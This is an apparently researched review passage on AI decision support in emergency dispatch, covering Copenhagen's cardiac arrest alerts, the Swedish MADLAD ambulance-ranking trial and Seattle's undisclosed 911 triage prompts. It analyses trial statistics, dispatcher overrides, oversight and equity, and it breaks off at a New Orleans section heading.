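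The dispatchers had little opportunity to learn when to trust the alerts. The system displayed 2,581 alerts during the trial, about 40 per dispatcher over 16 months, and about 33 of those 40 were false. With so few alerts, fatigue from their number seems a less likely problem than the low share of correct ones. Ambulance crews had no organised way of telling dispatchers what they had found, so a dispatcher who ignored an alert might never learn whether that had been a mistake.

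### Ignored alerts, or too little room for improvement

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers appear not to have complied with the alerts and that, in hindsight, the dispatchers should have received more training. That would mean dispatchers underused correct advice. Some evidence supports this, but the trial's design also made a positive result very unlikely.

The researchers had planned for a 10-point increase in recognition, roughly the gap between the program and the dispatchers in the 2014 recordings. But that gap was measured across all arrests, while the trial included only arrests that the program had flagged. Dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without seeing an alert, so even if the alerts had led them to recognise all of them, the gain would have been 9.5 points, less than the researchers had planned for. They could have seen part of the problem beforehand, since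 dispatchers had recognised 85% of the flagged arrests in 2014. At that rate, a 10-point gain would have required the alerts to make dispatchers recognise two-thirds of the arrests they would otherwise miss.

The paper reports a p-value of 0.15 for the difference in recognition but no confidence interval. The interval below is a new calculation from the published counts, using the standard formula for a difference between two proportions:

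(0.931 − 0.905) ± 1.96 × √(0.931 × 0.069 / 318 + 0.905 × 0.095 / 336) ≈ 0.026 ± 0.042.

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −1.6 to +6.8 percentage points. (One of the paper's tables prints 93.7% instead of 93.1% for the group that saw alerts. Using 93.7% would move the interval up slightly, but it would still include zero.) The result is compatible with alerts preventing more than half of missed arrests or making them somewhat more common. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a true increase from 90.5% to 93.1% would need about 1,750 arrests in each group, which would take about seven years at the rate Copenhagen collected them.

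So the trial does not show that the alerts are useless for recognition. If dispatchers had missed arrests as often with alerts as without them, they would have missed about 30 in the group that saw alerts, but they missed 22. The best single guess is that the alerts helped them recognize about eight arrests they would otherwise have missed, though chance alone could easily account for that difference.

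The lack of any gain in speed is harder to attribute to the design, because the alert came on average about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest, which left time to save. Yet dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one would have appeared. They seem to have worked at their own pace whether or not the alert was on the screen. This does not prove that they ignored it, since repeating the questions about consciousness and breathing would also have taken some of that time.

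It is unclear why dispatchers might have disregarded the alerts. Zicari and colleagues suggest that dispatchers may not have trusted a program that gave no reasons, may have felt that it was there to expose their failures, or may not have noticed a silent message. The researchers did not test these explanations. The trial also provides little evidence on whether dispatchers followed false alerts, a danger that researchers have studied in experiments with deliberately wrong advice. The paper does not separately report what dispatchers did when false alerts were shown and when they were hidden, a comparison that would have shown whether the alerts influenced them.

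### Weaknesses of the trial

The program processed only 74.7% of incoming calls because its server was too small. Blomberg and colleagues report that the failures were spread evenly over the day and across dispatchers, and they extended the trial to compensate. The downtime should not have biased the comparison, since only processed calls could enter either group. In daily use, however, missing a quarter of calls is a serious defect, and it would be dangerous if staff had come to rely on the alerts.

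The trial excluded 87.5% of calls after randomisation. Most of these exclusions were unavoidable, because 4,283 of the 4,588 excluded calls were false alerts, with no cardiac arrest to recognise. The researchers had also set the exclusion rules in advance. Such exclusions cause bias if the alert affects which calls remain. That could happen in principle, because the Danish registry used to confirm arrests includes patients who received CPR from a bystander, and an alert might prompt CPR. But the share of calls that remained was nearly the same in both groups, 12.3% with alerts and 12.6% without, so there is no sign of this bias.

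The trial randomized calls rather than dispatchers, so the same dispatchers worked with and without alerts. Learning from the alerts could have improved their performance on calls without them and reduced the difference between the groups. Alternatively, because dispatchers knew that a program was checking the call, they might have been reassured when no alert appeared, which would have worsened performance in the control group and made the alerts look more effective. Dispatchers' overall sensitivity was higher during the trial than in 2014, which is evidence against widespread reassurance, although other changes over that period may explain the rise.

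The researchers registered the trial late. In their paper, they give the date as August 2019, almost a year after the start, and explain that the regional ethics committee had not required earlier registration. A copy of the registry entry from Emergency Medical Services, Capital Region, Denmark (2019), lists the date of first posting as 27 December 2019, four days before enrolment ended. Late registration makes it harder for outsiders to check that the researchers chose their measure of success beforehand. This is less worrying here than in a trial that reports a success, because researchers trying to make the program look good would be unlikely to have chosen an outcome that didn't show success.

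The trial did not measure survival. The researchers told Zicari and colleagues that doing so would have required several centres or about eight years.

### Permanent use and later work

The service put the program into regular operation in autumn 2020, after the trial had finished but before its results appeared in January 2021. Region Hovedstaden's *Kunstig intelligens kommer patienterne til gavn* (2021), a catalogue of the regional government's AI projects, describes the program as permanent decision support under a heading that translates as "Artificial intelligence saves more lives". The service's director, Freddy Lippert, who co-authored both the 2019 study and the trial, says in the catalogue that the program makes it possible to recognise 10% more arrests. That figure is close to the difference between the program and the dispatchers in the old recordings. The catalogue does not mention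 that the trial found a gain of only 2.6 points, which might be due to chance.

Corti made a similar leap in its publicity. *Detecting Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Using Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Corti and the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), lists a 42.3% reduction in undetected arrests for the Danish program. That figure compares the 253 arrests that dispatchers missed in the 2014 recordings with the 146 that the program missed working alone, so it does not measure how dispatchers perform with the program's alerts. The report also presents results from pilots in France and Italy, again based on recorded calls. In the French test, 117 of 232 calls were cardiac arrests, so its ratio of true to false alerts would not apply to ordinary emergency calls.

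The 2023 review of the program's mistakes is more useful for improving it. Among the arrests that the program missed, the caller had described a completely different condition in 31%, had reported normal breathing in 28%, and had faced a language barrier in 23%. Better speech recognition might help with the language barriers, but analysing the words alone cannot detect a symptom that the caller never mentions. The review covers calls from the trial period, so it does not show how accurate the program has been since it became permanent, or whether dispatchers now use it differently. Work with Corti has moved on to other conditions. Præhospitalt Center's *Årsrapport 2024*, from the emergency service of neighbouring Region Zealand, describes a doctoral project that trained a program to recognise strokes from emergency calls.

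## Uppsala and Västmanland: ranking patients who wait for an ambulance

In two Swedish regions, researchers tested MADLAD, a program that ranks waiting patients to help dispatchers choose who gets the next free ambulance. Nurses have already judged that each of these patients needs an ambulance, though not urgently. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, report a randomised trial of the program that ran from February 2021 to December 2024. Dispatchers who saw the ranking sent the first ambulance to the most ill patient in 68.3% of situations, compared with 62.5% for dispatchers who did not see it. The ranking clearly changed what dispatchers did, whereas Copenhagen's alerts changed little. It is less certain that the ranking improved their choices, because the trial was too small.

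### The queue

The dispatch centres in Uppsala and Västmanland serve about half a million people with up to 32 ambulances. In each centre, two or three nurses answer calls and one dispatcher assigns the vehicles. A rule-based program guides the nurse's questions and leads to one of three results: an ambulance with lights and sirens (priority 1A or 1B), an ambulance without them (2A or 2B), or referral to other care. Dispatchers usually keep an ambulance in reserve for the next priority 1 call, so most patients in the queue are priority 2.

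In the trial, these patients waited a median of 45 minutes before an ambulance set off. According to Region Västmanland's *Sjukvårdens Larmcentral* (2025), a set of slides from the dispatch service, staff should reassess a 2A patient after 30 minutes and a 2B patient after an hour. Some patients are also sicker than their priority suggests, as Torlén Wennlund found in Stockholm.

### The first version and the 2018 records

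The Uppsala ambulance service developed the program between 2017 and 2020 with a grant of about 3.1 million kronor from Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova. According to Vinnova's project page, *EMDAI*, poor data quality delayed the program's introduction. The service updated the nurses' software in May 2019 to correct this and then had to collect new data. It also reworked the program after studying how dispatch staff made their decisions.

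Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues (2019), in *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*, trained an early version of the model on Uppsala's records of 24,608 patients from 2016 and 2017. After settling on their methods, they extracted the records of another 13,595 patients from 2018 and tested the model on those, so they could not adjust the methods to suit the 2018 results. They call the second set prospective, but the testing was retrospective because the patients had already been treated and no dispatcher had seen a score.

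The study measured accuracy with the c-index, which is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen patient who was admitted to hospital above one who was not, counting a tie as half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table also includes the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which combines vital signs such as breathing rate, blood pressure, pulse and temperature. NEWS can be calculated only after an ambulance crew reaches the patient.

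| Outcome | Nurses' priority | Model, from call data | NEWS, from the crew's measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission to hospital | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Intensive care or death in hospital | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Death within two days | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The model did better than the nurses' priorities on all three outcomes, but the comparison was somewhat unfair to the nurses. They had only four priority levels, which produces many ties, and they were judging who needed an ambulance rather than who would need a hospital bed. A severe allergic reaction, for example, needs a fast ambulance but often little hospital care afterwards.

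This difference mattered when the researchers worked out what would have happened if the model alone had set the priorities. In the lowest priority group, the share of patients who needed intensive care or died in hospital would have fallen from 4% to 1%. But the group would have included more patients who needed an ambulance crew. The share who needed treatment or other interventions from the crew would have risen from 60.5% to 75.0%, and the share whom the crew took to hospital with lights and sirens from 1.7% to 6.1%. Spangler and colleagues concluded that a dispatch tool should predict different outcomes, and that staff should be free to override its score.

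### The model used in the trial

The trial version predicted four outcomes, three of which concerned what the ambulance crew would find or do. Like the first version, it used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting some of the errors of the earlier ones.

The model had 2,367 inputs. Of these, 861 were specific answers to questions in the nurses' software, and 1,432 were words or two-word phrases that had appeared more than 500 times in the nurses' free-text notes. The rest covered the type of call, its time and location, and the patient's age and sex. The text inputs recorded which words occurred but little about their order. Including two-word phrases preserves some of the meaning that would otherwise be lost, since "no fever" can count differently from "fever".

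For each patient, the model estimated the probability of each outcome, and the program combined the four estimates using fixed weights:

| Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|
| The crew's first check of airway, breathing, circulation and consciousness finds something abnormal | 4 |
| The crew drives the patient to hospital with lights and sirens | 2 |
| The crew gives treatment such as oxygen or medication, or alerts the hospital in advance | 1 |
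| The patient is admitted within 72 hours or dies within 30 days | 1 |

In a hypothetical example without any rescaling of the estimates, patient A's four probabilities are 30%, 10%, 70% and 50%, and patient B's are 15%, 5%, 80% and 70%.

A: (4 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.10 + 0.70 + 0.50) / 8 = 0.325

B: (4 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.05 + 0.80 + 0.70) / 8 = 0.275

Patient A ranks first, although B is more likely to need treatment from the crew and a hospital bed. The weights therefore reflect a judgement about what makes a patient urgent. The researchers chose these weights so that the combined score would behave much like NEWS, which the trial also used as its measure.

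### What the dispatcher saw

When an ambulance came free and at least two eligible patients were waiting, the dispatcher ticked their names on the screen and pressed a button to compare them. A random number generator then determined whether the ranking appeared. In the control group, the program calculated and stored the scores without showing them.

In the other group, a mark appeared beside the patient with the highest score. It was red if the model's confidence in the ranking was high and orange if it was low, with the cutoff set to put roughly half of patients on each side. The dispatcher could click on the mark for details. In both groups, the dispatcher then talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and decided whom to send the ambulance to. The trial's registry entry, Uppsala University Hospital's *Machine Learning Assisted Differentiation of Low Acuity Patients at Dispatch (MADLAD)*,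 states that staff were "encouraged but not required to comply".

This gave a human real control over the decision. The dispatcher could take a minute or two, was allowed to disagree with the model, and had an obvious alternative, the other patient on the list. The nurses had also spoken to the callers, so they knew things the model could not get from their notes.

### The results

The analysis covered 1,245 situations involving 2,764 patients. All but 139 of the situations came from Uppsala, because Västmanland joined only in June 2024.

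| | Ranking hidden | Ranking shown |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | 585 | 660 |
| Most ill patient went first | 62.5% | 68.3% |
| Model's first choice went first | 54.0% | 80.9% |
| Average lead in NEWS of the patient who went first | 0.62 points | 1.08 points |
| Median time from comparison to dispatch | 202 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Median total wait of the patient who went first | 32 minutes | 29 minutes |

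The main result corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, p = 0.047). That interval ranges from no improvement over the control group's 62.5% to a gain of almost 11 percentage points.

Choosing at random would have put the sickest patient first in 55.7% of situations. Dispatchers without the ranking beat chance by 6.8 percentage points and those with it by 12.6, so the tool nearly doubled their improvement over chance. Dispatchers with the ranking still sent the first ambulance to the wrong patient in almost a third of situations. Spangler and colleagues suggest that NEWS may not match the need for an ambulance very well, or that such patients are difficult to judge by telephone.

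The ranking changed which patients dispatchers chose much more than it improved their accuracy. It raised the share of choices that matched the model's by 27 percentage points, but the share of correct choices by only 6. That is a net gain of about 22 correct choices for every 100 that the ranking changed. The other changes made no difference to accuracy or cancelled each other out.

Dispatchers who saw the ranking also took less than half as long to send the ambulance. The researchers had not planned this comparison and added it after talking to clinical and administrative staff. A faster choice is useful if the dispatchers' discussion with the nurses was just as good, but they may have saved time by discussing less. The trial did not record those conversations.

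### What "most ill" means

A choice counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS, calculated from the first vital signs the crew measured. Ties also counted as correct, so random choice is right more than 50% of the time, even though some situations involved three or more patients.

NEWS is widely used, predicts deterioration in many groups of patients, and depends on measurements by crews who did not know whether the dispatcher had seen a ranking. But it is an imperfect measure of who should go first, because someone with a broken hip may be in great pain and have nearly normal vital signs. The measure also treats a one-point lead the same as a ten-point lead. The average lead of the patient who went first was only 0.45 points greater with the ranking, and this difference was not statistically significant on the researchers' planned test (p = 0.086).

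The timing of the measurements is another problem, because crews examined the patient who went first earlier than the patients who had to wait. A patient who deteriorated while waiting would look as if they should have gone first. This affects both groups, so it probably distorts the comparison between them only a little, but it matters more for judging the dispatchers' overrides.

Spangler and colleagues are only partly convincing when they argue that NEWS is a fair test because it is independent of the outcomes on which they trained the model. They had weighted those outcomes to make the model's score resemble NEWS, and the most heavily weighted one, an abnormal first check by the crew, reflects much of what NEWS measures. The model also tended to give more priority than the dispatch nurses did to patients with breathing difficulty or with infection and fever, and NEWS awards points for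 abnormal breathing and temperature. The nurses had not been asked to predict NEWS. A planned second measure, based on the four outcomes, gave a similar result (69.6% against 63.0% in Uppsala), but it does not answer the objection because the model had been trained on those outcomes.

In the trial, a correct choice meant that the sicker patient got the earlier ambulance. Nobody measured whether this left patients better off.

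### Was the trial large enough?

The researchers expected the ranking to raise the share of correct choices from 65.3%, the figure in their pilot data, to 70.3%, the figure from a simulation. They wanted an 80% chance of detecting such an increase and calculated that this would take about 1,500 situations. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.653 × 0.347 + 0.703 × 0.297) / (0.703 − 0.653)² ≈ 1,370.

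Two groups would therefore need about 2,740 situations in total. The paper does not specify whether its 1,500 situations are for each group or for both together, but the registry entry from Uppsala University Hospital lists 1,500 situations, divided equally between the two groups, and 2,700 expected patients. With 1,500 situations in each group, there would have been at least 6,000 places for patients. The plan was thus for about 750 situations per group, a little over half the required number. Someone may have taken the number needed for one group as the total.

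With 1,500 situations, the chance of detecting a true 5-point gain was about 55%, not 80%. The researchers stopped the trial early so that it could form part of a doctoral thesis, and with the 1,245 situations they analysed, the chance was about 47%. They acknowledge that the trial was underpowered but attribute this to missing the target of 1,500, although the target itself was too low.

Small trials often fail to detect a real effect, and when their estimates do reach statistical significance, they tend to be too high. If the true gain were 5 points, the average gain among trials of this size that reached significance would be about 7. A small sample does not make a false positive more likely if the tool has no effect. The observed gain of 5.8 points is close to what the researchers had predicted from old records, which is somewhat reassuring, but it is still a rough estimate, and the next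 trial may well lower it.

The result is also fragile because some vital signs were missing, even after the researchers added hospital measurements. They filled the gaps several times with plausible values and pooled the results. Spangler and colleagues report that changing the starting number for this random process can make the main result significant or not significant. They had also replaced the method in their original plan with a stricter one, and they wrote the main analysis program before extracting the outcomes. These choices make it less likely that they steered the analysis towards a success.

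Dispatchers seem to have tried to get around the random assignment. The researchers had expected this, so comparing the same patients again gave the same assignment, but adding another patient could produce a new one. They excluded 350 comparisons in which no ambulance had left before the next comparison involving the same patients, and 200 of these had been assigned to the control group. Chance alone would rarely produce an imbalance this large, so some dispatchers evidently wanted to see the ranking. Patients in the two groups were similar in age and sex, but dispatchers may have tried again mainly when they found the choice difficult. That would have left easier situations in the control group and made the tool look less useful than it was.

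### When dispatchers disagreed with the ranking

Dispatchers who saw the ranking departed from it in 19.1% of situations. The researchers estimate that if they had always followed it, the sickest patient would have received an ambulance first in 72.2% of situations instead of 68.3%, so on this measure the overrides made decisions worse on average.

Almost all of the lost accuracy, 3.5 of the 3.9 points, came from dispatchers overriding the model when its confidence colour was red, which is when it was most reliable. The model's first choice was the most ill patient in 78.5% of situations marked red and 67.4% of those marked orange, but dispatchers followed the ranking almost equally often in both cases (81.7% for red and 80.3% for orange). The researchers calculated that if dispatchers had always followed the red rankings and made the same choices as before on the orange ones, accuracy would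 have been 71.8%, nearly as good as following every ranking.

The original plan did not include these estimates, and they probably overstate the model's performance. When a dispatcher overrode the ranking, the patient the model had ranked first had to wait, and the crew measured that patient's vital signs later. If the patient got worse while waiting, the model would appear to have been right. Dispatchers may also have had good reasons that NEWS does not measure, such as severe pain.

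Spangler and colleagues conclude that researchers need to understand how to build trust in such tools, but the figures support a narrower aim. Persuading dispatchers to follow orange rankings would gain little, because their own choices in those cases were about as good as the model's. Explaining what red means and showing staff how often red rankings have been right would help more. This evidence does not justify requiring dispatchers to follow red rankings, since more than a fifth of them were wrong even by the trial's own measure.

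The researchers found no clear change in compliance over time. The odds that a dispatcher followed the ranking fell by an estimated 2% a month, but this could have been chance (p = 0.07). If the decline was real, it would have cut those odds by more than half over the 46 months of the trial. Dispatchers' choices without the ranking did not improve over the same period, so there is no sign that they learned from the tool.

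### Safeguards and retraining

The trial's main safeguard was that it included only patients who were due to receive an ambulance and whom a nurse had already judged not to need one with lights and sirens. The worst likely mistake was therefore to make the sicker of two such patients wait for the next ambulance, which is less dangerous than delaying help for a cardiac arrest or refusing to send an ambulance. The ethics board allowed the researchers to inform patients by post afterwards, and the researchers removed 250 situations because a patient declined to take part.

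A monitoring committee was responsible for reviewing any reported incidents, and the paper says none were identified. This is only partly reassuring, because a patient's deterioration after an unremarkable decision may never be reported as an incident. The committee's independence is also unclear. The trial's registry entry, last updated in June 2023, states that the trial has no such committee. Douglas Spangler and Simon Morelli, who co-wrote the paper, appear in Region Västmanland's slides as staff of the dispatch service, and Spangler helped develop the tool. The researchers have published the program's source code and their analysis, so others can check much of the work.

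The committee also monitored the model for drift by tracking the correlation between patients' risk scores and their later NEWS values. It did not look at which group patients belonged to, so it could check the model without revealing whether the tool was working. Early in the trial it suspected a decline, and the researchers retrained the model on newer data in December 2021. They retrained it again in June 2024, when Västmanland joined. They changed only the data and kept the model's design.

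Because the model was retrained during the trial, the result applies to a maintained model, and a centre that installed the program without retraining it could not count on the same accuracy. Retraining was probably still the right decision, because continuing with a model that seemed to be failing would have put patients at risk just to keep the experiment cleaner. The paper gives no numerical threshold for retraining, so another centre would have to set its own.

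The researchers found no steady loss of accuracy after the updates. The estimated monthly change in the correlation was close to zero, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.01. This result makes rapid drift unlikely but does not rule out slow drift, because a loss of 0.01 a month would add up to a serious decline of 0.3 over the 30 months between the two updates.

### The part of the decision left out

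Before comparing patients, dispatchers had to exclude situations in which something other than medical risk affected the choice. These were situations in which the patients' calls had come in more than 30 minutes apart, their locations mattered, or conditions at the scene made waiting more or less dangerous, for instance because a patient was outdoors in the cold or already had healthcare staff with them.

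These exclusions made the trial safer and its question clearer, but they also removed the routing part of the decision. If the free ambulance is five minutes from one patient and 25 minutes from another whose risk score is slightly higher, the best choice depends on how much higher the risk is, when the next ambulance will be free and where it will be. The program's ranking covers only the difference in risk, and London's software had tried to handle the geography with unreliable data. Neither case is evidence that a program can weigh medical risk against distance well.

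The exclusions also limit how much of the queue the result covers. During the trial, 12,650 otherwise eligible patients waited more than 30 minutes, but dispatchers started comparisons for only 4,207. Some of the rest were probably alone in the queue or excluded, and dispatchers may have been too busy to press the button for others. If so, the trial provides little evidence about the busiest hours, when the order of the queue matters most.

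Other services would need to train and test their own version. The model depends on the questions and notes in software that only a few Swedish regions use, and in both centres nurses answer the calls. Spangler and colleagues expect a similarly accurate model to help more where call-takers have less medical training, because there would be more room for improvement. That is plausible, but the model would then rely on those call-takers' notes, which might leave out details a nurse would record.

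## Seattle and New Orleans: AI on live emergency calls without public notice

Seattle and New Orleans both began using AI on live 911 calls in late 2023 without telling callers. In Seattle, the software prompts dispatchers to refer some callers to a nurse line instead of sending an ambulance. In New Orleans, an automated voice answers some calls about car crashes when no call-taker is free. Researchers in Copenhagen and Uppsala published comparisons of calls with and without AI, but neither Seattle nor New Orleans has done so, and most of the evidence therefore comes from local reporters and the agencies themselves.

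### Seattle's nurse line

Seattle's practice became widely known in June 2026, when The Seattle Times published *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026). The nurse line predates the AI prompts. Since 2022, the fire department, which handles the city's medical 911 calls, has transferred some callers with minor problems to nurses in Texas. The nurses work for American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor. They can give advice, arrange a remote consultation, send the caller to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance.

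The department changed AMR's contract in the same year. Until then, the company generally faced penalties if its ambulances arrived late. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that the new terms exempted ambulances ordered by nurses from both the time standards and the tracking. If a dispatcher wrongly transfers a caller, that person can therefore wait for hours without the city knowing. EMS1 reports that a former council member who had supported the nurse line later said she was concerned about details that officials had not made clear at the time.

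In 2022, a dispatcher transferred 71-year-old Pamela Hogan to the nurse line. She rang 911 again several times, but her wait for an ambulance lasted more than ten hours, and she died without receiving care, according to her estate's lawsuit against the city and AMR. AMR settled in the summer of 2026. The live prompts began only in December 2023, so they played no part in her transfer. Some summaries still link the two, including OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, which says the software contributed to delayed responses and at least one wrongful death lawsuit. Hogan's case is evidence that the nurse line could fail badly even when no software was steering callers towards it.

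### From finished calls to live prompts

A 2019 agreement gave Corti, the company behind Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alerts, access to the department's 911 calls to train its software. Around that time, the department rebuilt its call-taking process with a custom Corti product. Chris Lombard, an assistant fire chief, told Beekman that the AI at first only checked finished calls to see whether dispatchers had asked the right questions. Staff had time to review only a small percentage of calls themselves. Corti's chief executive has written that AI has given Seattle "real-time, data-driven support" since 2019, but Lombard says live use began in December 2023.

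Since then, the software has analysed every medical 911 call in progress. When it classifies a call as suitable for the nurse line, it shows a message on the dispatcher's screen. The fire chief, Harold Scoggins, told the city council that the message depends on the caller's words, pace and tone. If he is right, the program uses more of the audio than the Copenhagen trial version, which used only words.

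Seattle's prompts also steer dispatchers toward sending less help, whereas Copenhagen's alerts steered them toward sending more. A Copenhagen dispatcher who followed a false alert sent an ambulance that nobody needed. In Seattle, a dispatcher who follows a wrong prompt may leave a sick person waiting, while one who ignores a correct prompt only ties up an ambulance. Automation bias is therefore more dangerous than underuse in Seattle, the reverse of the situation in Copenhagen.

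### The arguments for and against the prompts

The department mainly argues that dispatchers still make every decision. Lombard says they have the final authority and nobody penalises them for ignoring a prompt. Emily Brice of Northwest Health Law Advocates, a non-profit group, agrees that this is important but warns that incentives to agree with the AI could erode it. Dispatchers can also hear the caller, are allowed to disagree with the AI, and can send an ambulance instead, which is most of what an override requires. They may not have enough time, however, and a dispatcher with other calls waiting may welcome a reason to end the current one.

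The department also hoped that prompts would make triage more consistent. Every correct transfer keeps a crew free for someone else, and a caller with a minor problem may be better off with advice than a trip to hospital.

Several critics accept that AI might help but object to the arrangements surrounding the dispatcher's decision. Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer at the University of Washington, told Beekman he was not categorically against it but that "the governance is not matching the stakes."

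The department did not tell callers or state on its website that it used Corti, so a patient whom a dispatcher wrongly transferred had no way of knowing that software had suggested the transfer. The company had promoted its live prompts in a 2024 news release, and The Urbanist reported that the city's list of AI pilots included a fire department test of Corti, but few callers would have read either.

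Another complaint is that Corti's program had not received a surveillance review when Beekman reported on it. A Seattle ordinance requires one for technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice, and Corti's program analyses what patients say and how they say it. The department's dispatch software, by contrast, went through the audit that Garcia published in 2022.

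The most serious complaint is that nobody knows how the callers fare. Lombard said the department had no measures to share of whether the AI improved outcomes, and the city does not record how long people wait after a transfer. The dispatcher's authority cannot make up for this missing information. If the software flagged too many elderly callers with vague symptoms, each prompt might look reasonable during the call, and no dispatcher would handle enough of these callers to notice a pattern.

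### What the rise in referrals shows

In Corti's 2024 news release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the prompts with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. In late May 2026, a department spokesperson told Beekman that the increase was actually 32%. A Corti spokesperson said that it was in line with the department's protocols.

Even the lower figure may overstate the effect of the prompts. It is unclear from the figure whether the department counted referrals or their share of all calls, and Scoggins describes a rapidly rising call load. If the number of calls rose by 10% and referrals by 32%, the share of callers referred would have risen by only 20%. The nurse line was also fairly new when the prompts began, so dispatchers might have referred more callers to it as they became familiar with it.

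Even if the prompts did cause a 32% rise in referrals, whether that is good depends on who the extra callers were. In a hypothetical month without prompts, dispatchers refer 100 callers, 10 of whom need an ambulance. The table shows two ways prompts could increase referrals to 132.

| | Without prompts | With good prompts | With poor prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callers referred to the nurse line | 100 | 132 | 132 |
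| Nurse line was suitable | 90 | 120 | 95 |
| Caller needed an ambulance | 10 | 12 | 37 |

The department would report the same rise of 32 referrals whether good prompts led to 30 more suitable referrals and 2 more mistakes, or poor prompts led to 5 more suitable referrals and 27 more mistakes. It counts each referral before anyone can know whether it was right, so the total can't be used to tell good prompts from poor ones.

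Sayre had also hoped that dispatchers would begin to use the nurse line at similar rates, but reported at a 2025 symposium that they had not. The average referral rate can rise while large differences between dispatchers remain. For example, if one dispatcher used to refer 10% of callers and another 20%, and both now refer 32% more, their rates become 13.2% and 26.4%, which widens the gap between them.

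The department's two aims also partly conflict. Dispatchers who are free to ignore prompts will respond to them differently, which preserves the differences the prompts were supposed to reduce. If all dispatchers simply obeyed the software, their rates would probably have moved closer together, so the result is weak evidence that they don't all do so, though some may. Greater consistency would not have shown that referrals were right, because dispatchers can all make the same mistake.

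Sayre nevertheless told the symposium that "we have now validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it for more serious calls. That conclusion goes further than the published results. The risk of that step depends on what the new prompts recommend. Prompts that help dispatchers recognise a serious illness could do less harm when wrong than prompts that divert seriously ill callers from an ambulance.

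### The data that would settle the question

Judging the referrals requires following callers after the transfer.

| Question | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Did the prompt change the dispatcher's decision? | A record of every prompt and decision, with chance determining whether the dispatcher sees the prompt |
| Was the referral right? | The nurse's decision, the crew's findings if an ambulance went, and any hospital admission or death in the following days |
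| How long did the caller wait? | The time from the first 911 call to the ambulance's arrival |
| Did the caller try again? | Later 911 calls from the same person |
| Did dispatchers miss suitable callers? | The same outcomes for callers who received an ambulance straight away |

A nurse may order an ambulance even when the referral was correct, because some patients need transport but can safely wait. But it would be a warning sign if the prompts increased the share of transferred callers who urgently needed an ambulance.

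Serious mistakes are probably rare, so a proper comparison would need many calls. Suppose that when dispatchers see no prompt, 2% of the callers the software flags are seriously ill and wait too long. Researchers would need about 3,800 flagged calls in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%. The department has relevant experience, since Sayre co-authored the Copenhagen trial.

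At a council committee meeting in September 2026, officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the program's effectiveness, but they did not immediately give details. The evaluators will need AMR's records of nurse-ordered ambulances to answer the question about waits, because the city has none.

### The 2019 warning about equity

In a further report in November 2026, The Seattle Times revealed that a technology officer in the city government had warned the fire department in 2019 that experimenting with AI on medical calls carried equity risks. According to The Daily Chronicle's reprint, *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), she knew of research showing that AI can perpetuate bias based on traits such as race and gender. She recommended safeguards, including a plan to share details with the public, but apparently little came of these recommendations.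 FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) adds that her memo named accents and disabilities as well as race.

Such bias could arise, for example, if speech recognition misheard a caller with a strong accent and lost the one phrase that pointed to a serious illness. The rest of the call could then sound like a minor problem, and the software would suggest the nurse line. The dispatcher, who hears the caller directly, might catch the mistake, but would be less likely to do so if they also struggled with the accent. Language barriers were also common among the cardiac arrests that Corti's program missed in Copenhagen.

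Tone and pace could cause other errors. A disability can slow or slur a person's speech, and some people sound calm when they are in severe pain. The software might also learn from dispatchers' past decisions, and if they took some groups of callers less seriously, it could repeat that pattern.

None of this shows that Seattle's prompts are biased. Researchers could test for bias by comparing how often the software recommended the nurse line for different groups of callers who turned out to need an ambulance. That would require the follow-up data that the city lacks, along with information about callers' language, race and disabilities.

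### The council hearing and the calls for suspension

At the September meeting, Scoggins stressed that dispatchers remain in control. Councilmember Rob Saka welcomed this, saying that "humans must be in the loop, remain in the loop, end to end," as KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reports. But the city's oversight ends when a call is transferred to AMR. Scoggins told the committee that AMR is responsible for tracking these calls and that "they are now out of our system."

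Bob Kettle, who chairs the committee, pointed out that the city therefore cannot know whether Hogan's experience was an aberration. After the meeting, Kettle told Beekman that the city should track waits for nurse-ordered ambulances and consider setting time standards for them. Some other cities with nurse lines already do both. Seattle would need AMR's consent because the company signed a new five-year contract in 2025. Scoggins said the department had not yet asked for it.

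By then, the city had assessed a different Corti product. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), dated 31 August, covers a trial of an app that transcribes conversations between crews and patients. Crews tell patients about the app beforehand, and patients can refuse. The crew's notes remain the authoritative record, and a crew member checks the transcript and the extracted information before copying anything into the medical record. The assessment does not cover the prompts on 911 calls, although those can affect whether a crew comes promptly.

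Asking for consent at the start of an emergency call would take time and could confuse the caller. But the department could publish a description of the prompts and tell patients afterwards if one had appeared during their call. Lombard promised in June that the department would be open about its AI from then on. The mayor's office said it would develop a way to reassess uses of AI that the city had already authorised.

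After the 2019 memo became public, experts called for the department to suspend the AI until it completed a public evaluation, according to FireRescue1. A suspension would protect patients if the prompts are often wrong, but it would send crews to more minor cases if the prompts correctly identify callers whom a nurse can help. The department has not published the evidence needed to judge how accurate the prompts are, which is a good reason to be cautious with software that steers people away from ambulances.

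The department could also replace the live prompts with a silent trial, which would produce data without diverting any caller from an ambulance. The trial would not satisfy critics who object to analyzing calls without notice. It also would not help callers whom dispatchers transfer, on their own judgement, to a nurse line with no time standards.

### The New Orleans voice agent

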